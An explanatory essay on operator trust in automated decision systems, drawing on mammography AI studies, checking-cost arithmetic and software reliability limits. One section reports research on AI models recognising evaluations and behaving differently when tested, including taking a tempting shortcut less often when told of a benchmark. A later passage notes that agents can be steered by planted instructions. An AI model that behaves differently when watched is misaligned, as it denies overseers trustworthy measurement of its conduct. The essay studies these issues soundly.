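# Trust in automated decision systems: whether operators can ever trust them fully, and what makes their trust well founded

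## What trust, reliance and calibration mean, and when relying on a system pays

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It concerns people who work with a machine that recommends or makes decisions, such as pilots with autopilots, control-room staff with alarms, doctors with diagnostic software and programmers with AI agents. The machine is called an automated decision system, and the person who can accept, check or override its output is called the operator. Operators can make the mistake of acting on false output or rejecting true output, and most of the research is about making both mistakes rarer. A harder question is whether an operator could ever be justified in trusting a system fully, which means relying on it in every situation, without checks or conditions and without being ready to withdraw that trust. The answer depends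 on how these terms are defined and on calculations about errors and their consequences.

### A radiologist and an AI reader

In Germany's breast-screening programme two radiologists read every set of mammograms independently, and if either of them sees something suspicious the case goes to a consensus conference. From July 2021 to February 2023 radiologists at 12 sites could do their reading with a commercial AI system, Vara MG. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the programme in that period, 260,739 of them with at least one reader using the AI. (Some of the authors work for the company that sells it.)

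The software puts a "normal" tag on examinations that its model scores as highly unsuspicious, and the radiologist sees the tag in her worklist before she opens the images. For the few examinations scored as highly suspicious, the software shows nothing at first. If she judges the images clean, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and she has to accept or reject the alert. The software gives no output for examinations in between.

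Suppose one of these radiologists, late in the day, has a stack of examinations tagged normal. She could read each one as if it had no tag, or glance at it and move on. Her *trust* is her attitude to the tag. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its definition, describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. The radiologist's situation is uncertain because she does not know whether the images show a tumour, and she is vulnerable because, if the tag is wrong, a patient she is responsible for comes to harm.

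She *relies* on the system when she acts on its output, or on the absence of an alert, without working out the answer herself. Because reliance is behaviour, researchers can observe it, and Eisemann and colleagues measured reading times. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those with an alert. Reliance does not explain all of the gap between 16 and 30 seconds. Images that the model scores as unsuspicious are presumably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time the readers who worked without AI.

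*Trustworthiness* is how well the system actually performs the task in the conditions of use. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, readers found 20 cancers, about one in 7,700. The tag's error rate is at least this high, since cancers that the readers also missed will come to light only in follow-up. The 20 catches also don't show exactly how well radiologists catch the tag's mistakes. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so a colleague who never saw the tag may have made some of the catches.

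The radiologist's trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Trusting the system more than that tends to lead to *misuse*, which is relying on it too much, and trusting it less tends to lead to *disuse*, which is relying on it too little. Parasuraman and Riley introduced both terms in 1997, and Lee and See adopt them and give examples from industry. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

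In screening, misuse would be passing a tagged examination when an ordinary reading would have shown a tumour, and disuse would be rejecting an alert about a real tumour. The German radiologists saw 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many of those rejections were disuse and how many were good judgement, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

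A few related terms are easy to confuse with misuse. *Automation bias* means using a system's output in place of one's own search for information and making errors as a result. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when an operator clears the wrongly tagged examination. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it, as when an operator recalls a woman on a false alert even though her earlier images explain the shadow.

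### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Matching the overall level of trust to the system's capability is a crude standard, and Lee and See add two more. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with the system's capability. An operator whose trust barely changes as the system goes from poor to excellent has low resolution, even if her trust is right on average. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) and to a particular moment or context (temporal specificity). An operator with low specificity trusts every part of the system equally, in every situation.

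The difference matters because a single product's capability varies a good deal. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on the past examinations of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system recalled 6.5% of the women overall, but 10.9% of those imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's older model. It recalled fewer of the women attending for the first time than the first human reader did (7.1% against 11.8%), but more of the women who had attended before than the human readers did. A radiologist who trusted its recalls equally in every case could have the right level of trust on average, yet trust it too much or too little for each machine and each group of women.

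Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London sites, without affecting patients' care. They had set its threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall, using data from 2016. In 2023, at the two services that ran the sites, it recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recommended recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The team reviewed the figures after about two weeks and raised the threshold, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The system had not become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. On the standard measure of that ability, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on both the old and the new images. But the threshold no longer suited the women being screened and the equipment in use, so anyone who based their trust on the earlier results would have been miscalibrated from the start.

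A system's trustworthiness depends on where and when it is used, so an operator's trust can match it today for a bad reason. *Warranted trust* rests on the system's trustworthiness and would change if that changed. *Habitual trust* persists from routine and no longer responds to evidence, though it may be calibrated by luck.

### People who trust more do not reliably rely more

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They warn against inferring trust from behaviour or predicting behaviour from a trust questionnaire. In the psychological scheme they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to work without it.

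How loosely trust guides reliance can partly be measured. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had recorded both people's stated trust and how far they depended on the automation. The average correlation across people was "quite low". *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a dissertation, gives the numbers from an earlier version of the review. Over 25 reported correlations, the weighted mean was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the 0.71 came from a sample of six people.

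Trust may be more visible in where people look. When Patton excluded one study that had counted clicks for extra information rather than eye movements, the correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.31, meaning people who trusted more tended to watch less. But that figure comes from two small studies.

A low correlation between trust ratings and dependence across people does not show that trust has no effect on behaviour. People use rating scales differently, so one person's five out of seven may be another's six. These differences can hide the relationship even if each person relies on the machine more as their own trust grows. Patton and Wickens's other result suggests that trust and dependence do rise together. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised both, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. The review does rule out the common practice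 of using either as a measure of the other.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army aeromedical report, found no link between trust and reliance. In the study, 17 army aviators performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once in five-minute trials. Automation was available for each task and was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation before the trials and another on their trust in this system after each one. Neither their answers nor the automation's reliability predicted how long they left it on.

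The type of task and the workload did predict whether the aviators used the automation. They handed over tracking and resource management, which need constant attention, more often than communications or system monitoring. When the system prompted them to switch the automation on, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high.

A correlation of 0.15 would be hard to detect with 17 people, so Ranes and colleagues' result is compatible with the small positive link in the review and is evidence only against a strong link. The aviators were indifferent to the automation's reliability, and the researchers suggest that they may have regarded both 70% and 90% as good enough. That would make sense for people handling four tasks, because without the automation they would often have neglected one. Relying on the automation did help, as the task score rose by about one point for every 10%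 more use.

Institutions that make rules for operators have mostly regulated their conduct rather than their trust. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the rules and guidelines on AI that apply in the New York courts and found that the documents that impose duties on lawyers do not invoke trust. They require a lawyer to understand a tool's limits and to verify its output in proportion to the tool and the task. The lawyer, like the radiologist, must still work out how much verification is proportionate.

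### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the system's output is wrong with probability *e*. A check catches an error, when there is one, with probability *c*. An error that slips through causes a loss *L*, and the check itself costs *k* in time and effort. An operator who does not check can expect to lose *e* × *L*. If she does check, only the errors that she fails to catch still hurt, so she can expect to lose *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, plus the cost *k*. Subtract one from the other and the rule is short. Check when

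*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose an uncaught error loses 10,000, and a check costs 30 in the same currency and catches 60% of errors. At an error rate of 1%, each check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60 on average, twice its cost. At 0.3%, it is worth only 18, so the operator loses 12 on average each time she checks. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%. If the system improves from 1% to 0.3%, it makes sense for her to check less, even though she is as careful as before and the stakes are the same. A drop in checking is therefore not, by itself, evidence of laziness or bias.

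The German figures show roughly how the rule applies in practice. Examinations tagged normal took 39 seconds each to read on average (a few long readings pull the mean well above the median). Reading all 154,891 once takes roughly 1,700 hours. The readers found 20 cancers in them, so finding each one took at least 84 hours of a radiologist's time. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled leaving the tagged examinations unread. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of the group without AI, hardly less than the 17.6% they observed with the reading. Whether 84 hours is too much for one cancer found early depends on *L* and on what else the radiologists would have done with the time.

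The terms of the rule match the three things Williams says anyone must know about a tool's failures before relying on it: how often it fails, how badly, and how likely somebody is to notice in time. Williams finds that studies of legal AI have measured only the first, tool by tool and with methods too different to compare. The third is easy to forget. A lawyer can catch a fabricated case by looking up the citation. But if the draft leaves out a controlling precedent, nothing in the draft points to the omission, and she can find it only by redoing the research. Rereading the draft will almost never catch that kind of error, so under the rule it is worth almost nothing as a check, however high the stakes are, even if someone signs to certify that a review took place.

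*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops the same idea into a full model, in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and, if so, how much effort to put into verifying the result. The paper defines the "verification surplus" as the AI's error rate, times the chance of detecting an error at a given level of effort, times the gain from correcting it, minus the cost of the effort. The gain is smaller than the loss the error would cause, because redoing the task has its own cost and the worker may get it wrong. Each further unit of effort catches fewer additional errors and costs more than the last, so the best amount of checking is usually somewhere between none and everything.

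In the model, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating either all of them or none, except in ties. A tiny difference in how well two workers verify can then lead one to delegate and check the results and the other to delegate without checking, even though neither is biased or misinformed.

The other result concerns who bears the loss *L*. In the settings that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. In the example above, if an error would cost the hospital 10,000 and the radiologist personally only 2,000, then at an error rate of 1% the check is worth 60 to the hospital and 12 to her. Since checking costs her 30, she skips it. That is the right choice given her own stakes, but the hospital loses a check it wanted. Accountability, which means having to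 explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, is one way to close the gap between her stakes and the hospital's. This is a theorem about an ideal worker who knows the error rate, not an observation of real workers, but it shows that oversight can decline without a psychological cause.

The simple rule leaves out two things, and both are reasons to check more than it suggests.

The error rate *e* should be the rate for the case at hand, not the average. Suppose a system is wrong in 3 cases out of 1,000. In 100 of those 1,000 cases, which are of a recognisable kind such as poor images, it is wrong 2.1% of the time. In the other 900 it is wrong 0.1% of the time. An operator who goes by the average of 0.3% checks nothing. If she checked everything, she would lose 12,000 overall. If she checks only the poor images, each check saves 126 on average and costs 30, so she gains 9,600.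 The whole gain comes from specificity, that is, from knowing where the system is weak.

The other omission is that checks also provide information about *e* itself. An operator who stops checking because errors are rare cannot notice when they become common. A check that is not worth making for one examination alone may therefore be worth making for its benefit over the next thousand. At the London sites, the system was recalling more women than the team had aimed for, and Kelly and colleagues found out because they were monitoring its recall rate and reviewed it after about two weeks.

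### Why an alarm and a silence deserve different trust

A device that sounds an alarm has two error rates that matter to the operator, not the single rate considered so far, and the two can be very different.

A hypothetical screening test has 95% sensitivity, meaning it flags 95% of people who have the disease, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of people who don't. (Lee and See use "specificity" in a different sense.) If one person in a hundred has the disease, then among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 9,900 are well. The test flags 95 of the ill people and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the well people, or 495.

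That makes 590 alarms, of which 95, or 16%, are true. The system raises no alarm for the remaining 9,410 people, and it is wrong about 5 of them, or about one in 1,900.

No single level of trust suits this device, because its alarms are wrong five times out of six and its silence is almost never wrong. Under the checking rule, with the earlier numbers, a check after silence is worth about 3 against a cost of 30. An alarm needs a closer look before anyone acts on it as a diagnosis, but it is still very useful because it raises the probability of disease from 1% to 16%. People who conclude from the false alarms that the device is useless have confused whether an alarm is enough for a diagnosis with whether it is informative.

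The figures also depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In a clinic where one patient in ten has it, the same device gives 950 true alarms and 450 false ones per 10,000 patients, so an alarm is right 68% of the time. Of the 8,600 patients who get no alarm, 50 have the disease, or 0.58%. Checking a patient who gets no alarm is therefore worth 35, which is now enough to justify the check.

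Real systems show the same asymmetry, with worse figures. In Kelly and colleagues' test on past examinations, the AI recalled 6.5% of women and detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000, so about 14% of its recalls were cancers. Its decisions not to recall are harder to score. The researchers counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, including those that appeared between screening rounds and those found at the next one. By that measure, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, and about one in 120 of the women it did not recall had cancer. Its sensitivity was 91.3% if only the cancers found at the original screening count, but that figure uses the human readers' own findings as the yardstick and so leaves out any cancer that everybody missed. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7% on the 39-month measure.

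Because of this asymmetry, some researchers, including Patton, use "reliance" only for going along with a system's silence and call going along with an alarm "compliance". Both are reliance in the broader sense, but the German alerts illustrate why the distinction is useful. Of the 2,233 alerts that radiologists saw, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, about 9%, so a radiologist who rejected half of them was not obviously being stubborn. A radiologist had already judged all of these examinations clean, so cancers were likely to be rare among them.

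### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Whether an operator relies well on a system is an empirical question, and the obvious ways of measuring it are misleading. For example, an operator might receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and accept 88 of the right ones and reject 2 of the wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so she ends up right in 88 + 2 = 90 cases, the same number the system would have got right without her.

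For a given tool and task, Williams proposes measuring how often the operator accepts correct output (98% in the example) and how often she catches incorrect output (20%). Her rates can be compared with those of two colleagues who receive the same advice.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Agreement with the system | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
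| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 88 | 2 | 96 | 90 |
| Rejects freely | 81 | 9 | 82 | 90 |

Final accuracy is the same for all the operators. Their agreement with the system ranges from 100% to 82%, but a manager can't tell from that who is doing better. Only the two separate rates show that the third operator can spot the system's mistakes but also overrides it needlessly nine times, while the first contributes nothing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this case against measuring agreement alone. They use *over-reliance* for accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* for rejecting right advice, and count reliance as appropriate only if people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so most of the measured rates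 describe people who do not do the task for a living.

The same calculation shows that human correction can improve a very accurate system only slightly. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, oversight helps only if the operator rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100. An operator who catches the one error but also overturns one correct recommendation has gained nothing, and if she overturns two, she makes the results worse.

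In most real work the two errors are not equally serious, and rejecting the system's answer does not always mean adopting the opposite one. In the German programme, 8,032 of the examinations tagged normal in the AI group still went to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of those women, and 20 turned out to have cancer. Hardly anyone would consider an unnecessary follow-up examination as serious as a missed tumour, yet weighting them equally would make the radiologists' disagreement with the tag look disastrous, with 1,885 mistakes and 20 successes. Combining the two rates into a verdict therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of error, which is a judgement about medicine, law or whatever the work is.

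This way of scoring also conflicts with the checking rule. At an error rate of 0.3%, our first operator saved money by not checking. Over 1,000 cases she will have accepted about three wrong outputs, and each is over-reliance by Raees and Papangelis's definition, even though she did nothing wrong by the rule. I think both can stand, because the definition concerns a decision's outcome, while the rule concerns whether the decision was reasonable given what she could know and what it would have cost to know more. The three errors count against her only if she could have foreseen them. If they were scattered at random, she was unlucky. If two of them were among the poor images, she could have caught those two at little expense by checking the poor images.

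## Whether any evidence could justify full trust

An operator who checks only the poor images relies on the system for the rest, on the condition that they resemble images it has handled well. Full trust has no such condition, and the definitions alone partly rule it out, because an operator who would never withdraw her trust does not have warranted trust, even if the system happens to be perfect. The remaining question is whether an operator who stayed willing to change her mind could ever have enough evidence to drop every check and condition.

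The argument that she could not has four premises:

1. Only evidence about the situations in which she will use the system can justify her trust in it.
2. Past performance is weak evidence about situations unlike those in the past.
3. Testing cannot rule out failures that are rare and catastrophic.
4. Systems and their surroundings change after testing, so the evidence goes out of date.

If all four premises are true, there will always be some situation in which she has no good grounds for skipping a check. (A separate argument, from accountability, holds that someone who must answer for a decision cannot hand it over completely.) Each premise faces an objection, and some of these objections limit what the argument proves.

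### Evidence that other people hold

People ride lifts every day without knowing when anyone last inspected the brakes, and we don't usually call them reckless. If justified trust needs evidence, these passengers seem to lack that evidence.

Lift passengers do not check the lift themselves, but other people hold evidence that it is safe. Engineers designed it with a safety margin, inspectors visit it, and the neighbours rode it this morning. A passenger still does not trust the lift fully, because her reliance has conditions, though she rarely has to think about them. She takes the stairs if there is a notice on the door or if the lift dropped a few centimetres yesterday.

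An operator can rely on other people's evidence in the same way. A radiologist who joins a hospital may reasonably use its AI reader because the hospital approved it, provided the approval was based on evidence about that hospital's machines and patients, since the British results varied a good deal from one machine to another. So the first premise still holds, as long as the evidence may be someone else's.

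### How far a good record reaches

In an essay, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call absolute, verified trust an unachievable ideal and contrast it with conditional trust. They describe weather forecasters who answered "No, never" when an interviewer asked whether they trusted their technology. The forecasters then said that they look for evidence that confirms the computer's output and for evidence that contradicts it.

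Forecasters use computer models every working day, so by "never" they seem to mean that they still have to check today's sky even if yesterday's forecast was good. What people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do on a busy shift, but a later study is consistent with their account. *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about two new AI products, one for severe hail and one for types of storm. It found that forecasters decide over time whether such guidance is trustworthy, not when they first meet it. Forecasters are well placed to do this because the two products look at most 36 hours ahead, so they soon see whether the guidance was right, whereas a radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a tumour.

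The more conditions differ from those in which a system earned its good record, the less that record helps to justify trust. Schraagen (2024) argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that a military drone that performs well in peacetime trials may not be robust enough for combat, because AI depends on plentiful data and stable conditions, and war destroys both.

The natural objection is that engineers routinely predict how a thing will behave in new situations because they know how it works. A bridge that carries a load much heavier than any lorry will also carry the lorries, so nobody needs to test it with every possible one. Knowing the mechanism therefore lets engineers treat a few tests as evidence about many untested cases.

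This is right for physical structures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why it works less well for software. If a system survives heavy loads, we can infer that it will survive light ones only if its behaviour varies smoothly and engineers can say what counts as stress. But software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and a program that survives a difficult input may fail on an easy one. So the second premise is strongest for complex software and weakest for simple machines whose workings people understand.

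### Failures too rare to find by testing

If a system fails with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, and statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would put it below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the *rule of three*: after *n* independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

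A thousand cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would require running a single system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that the requirement is less strict than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a rate of one failure per billion hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

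Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement ten times stricter: one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a single copy of the software would run for 1,141,550 years before its first failure, and even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one. Fixing faults along the way does not shorten the wait enough. They took data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the rates would keep falling the same way. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

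Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has watched a system run without failure for a time *t*₀ and knows nothing else about it. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and of another 10,000 is 9%. Anyone who wants to be confident of a million hours after a thousand-hour test must have been almost as confident before the test.

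The main objection to the third premise is that this belief could come from something other than testing, such as the developer's record. If a company has built ten systems by the same method and all ten met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a chance of 11/12 that the next one will meet it too. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it will fall short, which is high for a nuclear plant.

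Mathematical proof is more promising because it can cover every input, including those nobody has tried. But people and proof software make mistakes, and a proof is about a formal description of the system and its environment. If that description leaves out something that matters, the system can fail even though the proof is sound. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that methods of proof have improved but that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without those figures, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof should add. If there is one chance in a thousand that a proof omits something important, an operator who has only the proof to go on cannot be more than 99.9% confident that the proved property holds.

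A third idea is to have a second system check the first. Suppose each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong together once in a million cases. However, Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs that separate teams write for the same task still tend to fail on the same inputs. If all the errors fall in the hardest 1% of cases, where each system is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as independence would suggest.

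*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues, however, that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system with only one input a day would need little more than a year of testing to meet their requirement, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. The testers would also have to know the right answer to every input. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that simulation had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the simulator and the answers used to check the system were correct. In medicine, getting the right answers is often the slow part, as with the 39 months of follow-up in the British mammography study.

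Flight-control computers seem to be a counterexample, since pilots and passengers rely on them on every flight. According to *Design for Validation*, a paper on how to build systems that engineers can properly assess, the British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 although its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Strigini think that people can still accept the risk when the evidence falls short of the requirement, but that they should do so openly and not pretend that the requirement has been met. Experience then adds evidence. In their example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If no catastrophic failure occurred in that time, the rule of three would put the failure rate below three in 100 million hours. Most people would board the plane even though that bound is thirty times weaker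 than the requirement.

### Systems that change, and models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that the system in use is the one that people tested, which often isn't true. Developers fix faults, and a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure, so strictly speaking each update sets the count of hours without failure back towards zero. The conditions in which a system is used also change, as the London screening sites found with their outdated threshold.

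Unlike ordinary software, some AI models can often tell whether they are in a test, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a larger test of the same kind gives a more precise measure of how it behaves when tested, but operators need to know how it behaves in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and leading commercial models also did well above chance. The ability is spreading quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

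The effect on behaviour is harder to determine. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI draws on. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar situations taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

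All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though one might expect them to behave better. The result depended on what the model took the test to be about. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite response.

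A smaller experiment found a more worrying pattern, in which a model behaved better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls it "very tentative". Still, the drop from 34% to 7% is large, and together with the OpenAI result it means that test results can be wrong in either direction, so nobody can correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

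Developers acknowledge that they cannot measure the problem well. Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about its own measurements. Anthropic also examines its models' internal states. For Claude Mythos 5.2, these examinations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic has published little on how those choices changed, for better or worse.

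A model that recognises a test may not act on that recognition, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies in which the effect was small or uncommon. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests, depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models which mention a test behave much as they otherwise would. But OpenAI reports that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests than the last, so older reassuring results, such as those from the 2025 study, may not apply to a new model.

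Operators can respond to the fourth premise by continuing to measure the system after deployment, preferably on real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This is good advice, but it does not justify full trust. Measuring is pointless unless someone is ready to act on a bad result, and trusting a system fully involves giving up that readiness.

### Nobody verifies human colleagues either

The argument against fully trusting a machine may seem to prove too much, because it applies equally to people. A surgeon cannot inspect her anaesthetist's brain, no hospital has watched him work for 340,000 years, and he too behaves differently when an examiner is present.

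People cannot be fully trusted either, and most institutions act accordingly. In the German screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram because neither is fully trusted. Human fallibility therefore leaves the argument against full trust in automated systems intact. But the possibility that a system might fail in some untested way is no reason to prefer a person who might fail too. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where people are known to be quite prone to failure and a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

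Organisations still have a reason to treat people and software differently. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, lists four things that organisations have for people and mostly lack for software. A colleague who signs off on a change is responsible for it, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. People work slowly enough for reviews and meetings to keep up. Outsiders can steer an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, which is easier than deceiving a trained employee. And people tend to say when they don't know enough, whereas AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they write.

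Dykstra does not claim that delegating to people is safe, and the first two differences could shrink as organisations adapt. The last difference affects the operator most directly. A colleague's hesitation helps her choose which cases to check, but if a system sounds equally sure about everything, she needs another way to find out where it is weak.

### Never fully, but often enough

The four premises support the claim that no evidence justifies full trust, but not the much stronger claim, sometimes drawn from them, that no evidence can justify skipping a check on a particular task. The checking rule from the previous section shows why the stronger claim does not follow.

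After *n* clean cases, the rule of three puts the error rate *e* below about 3/*n*. An operator can therefore reasonably stop checking once

*n* > 3 × *c* × *L* / *k*.

With the earlier numbers (a loss *L* of 10,000, a checking cost *k* of 30 and a catch rate *c* of 60%), that takes 600 clean cases. Many systems could produce that many in a week. The estimate is cautious because it uses the upper bound on the error rate rather than the most likely rate.

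The 600 cases have to resemble the ones she will stop checking. If one image in ten is poor, 600 cases without an error include only about 60 poor images, and the upper bound on the error rate for those is 3/60, or 5%. That is ten times the break-even rate of 0.5%, so she should keep checking the poor images even though the system has not yet got one wrong.

The number of clean cases an operator needs also grows in proportion to the loss an error would cause. If an error costs 10 million instead of 10,000, the operator needs 600,000 clean cases. Full trust covers every situation, including those in which the loss has no obvious limit, so no finite record is long enough to justify it. The 340,000 years are an obstacle for someone who wants to leave an aircraft to software on the strength of testing alone, but they have no bearing on whether a clerk may stop checking an invoice reader.

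Staying ready to change her mind also takes little work, because reviewing overall recall rates, as the London team did, takes far less than rereading every image.

### Decisions without a right answer

The cases so far have had a factual right answer, such as whether the woman had cancer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions have no such answer and that the idea of calibrated trust does not fit them.

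In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, with fog around her and a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. She takes it, and it is shorter, but it has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. It is unclear whether her trust was calibrated. She was right to believe the tool about length, but length was only part of what mattered to her, and perhaps she should have waited for the fog to clear or turned back.

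Calibration requires a standard for what counts as a correct output. Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a *large-world* problem, they know these only in part and may work them out as they go. A tool can even change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging it while she is using it. Benk and Sokol claim only that researchers apply calibration to large-world problems without asking whether it fits, not that trust is irrelevant.

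One reply is that calibration needs a better formal model. Guo and colleagues (2024) used statistical decision theory to build one, defining appropriate reliance as what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. Benk and Sokol answer that this model works only when the goals are known and the problem is well defined, and that getting to that point is the hard part.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a formal measure of warrant that does not require a known right answer. They ask a language model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it without changing its meaning, add details, and move it to a broader or related context. A recommendation has no warrant if it changes when they merely repeat or reword the question, and strong warrant if it holds up through all four kinds of test. In their validation,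 recommendations with more warrant also attracted more agreement among people for all seven models, and the relationship was statistically significant for six.

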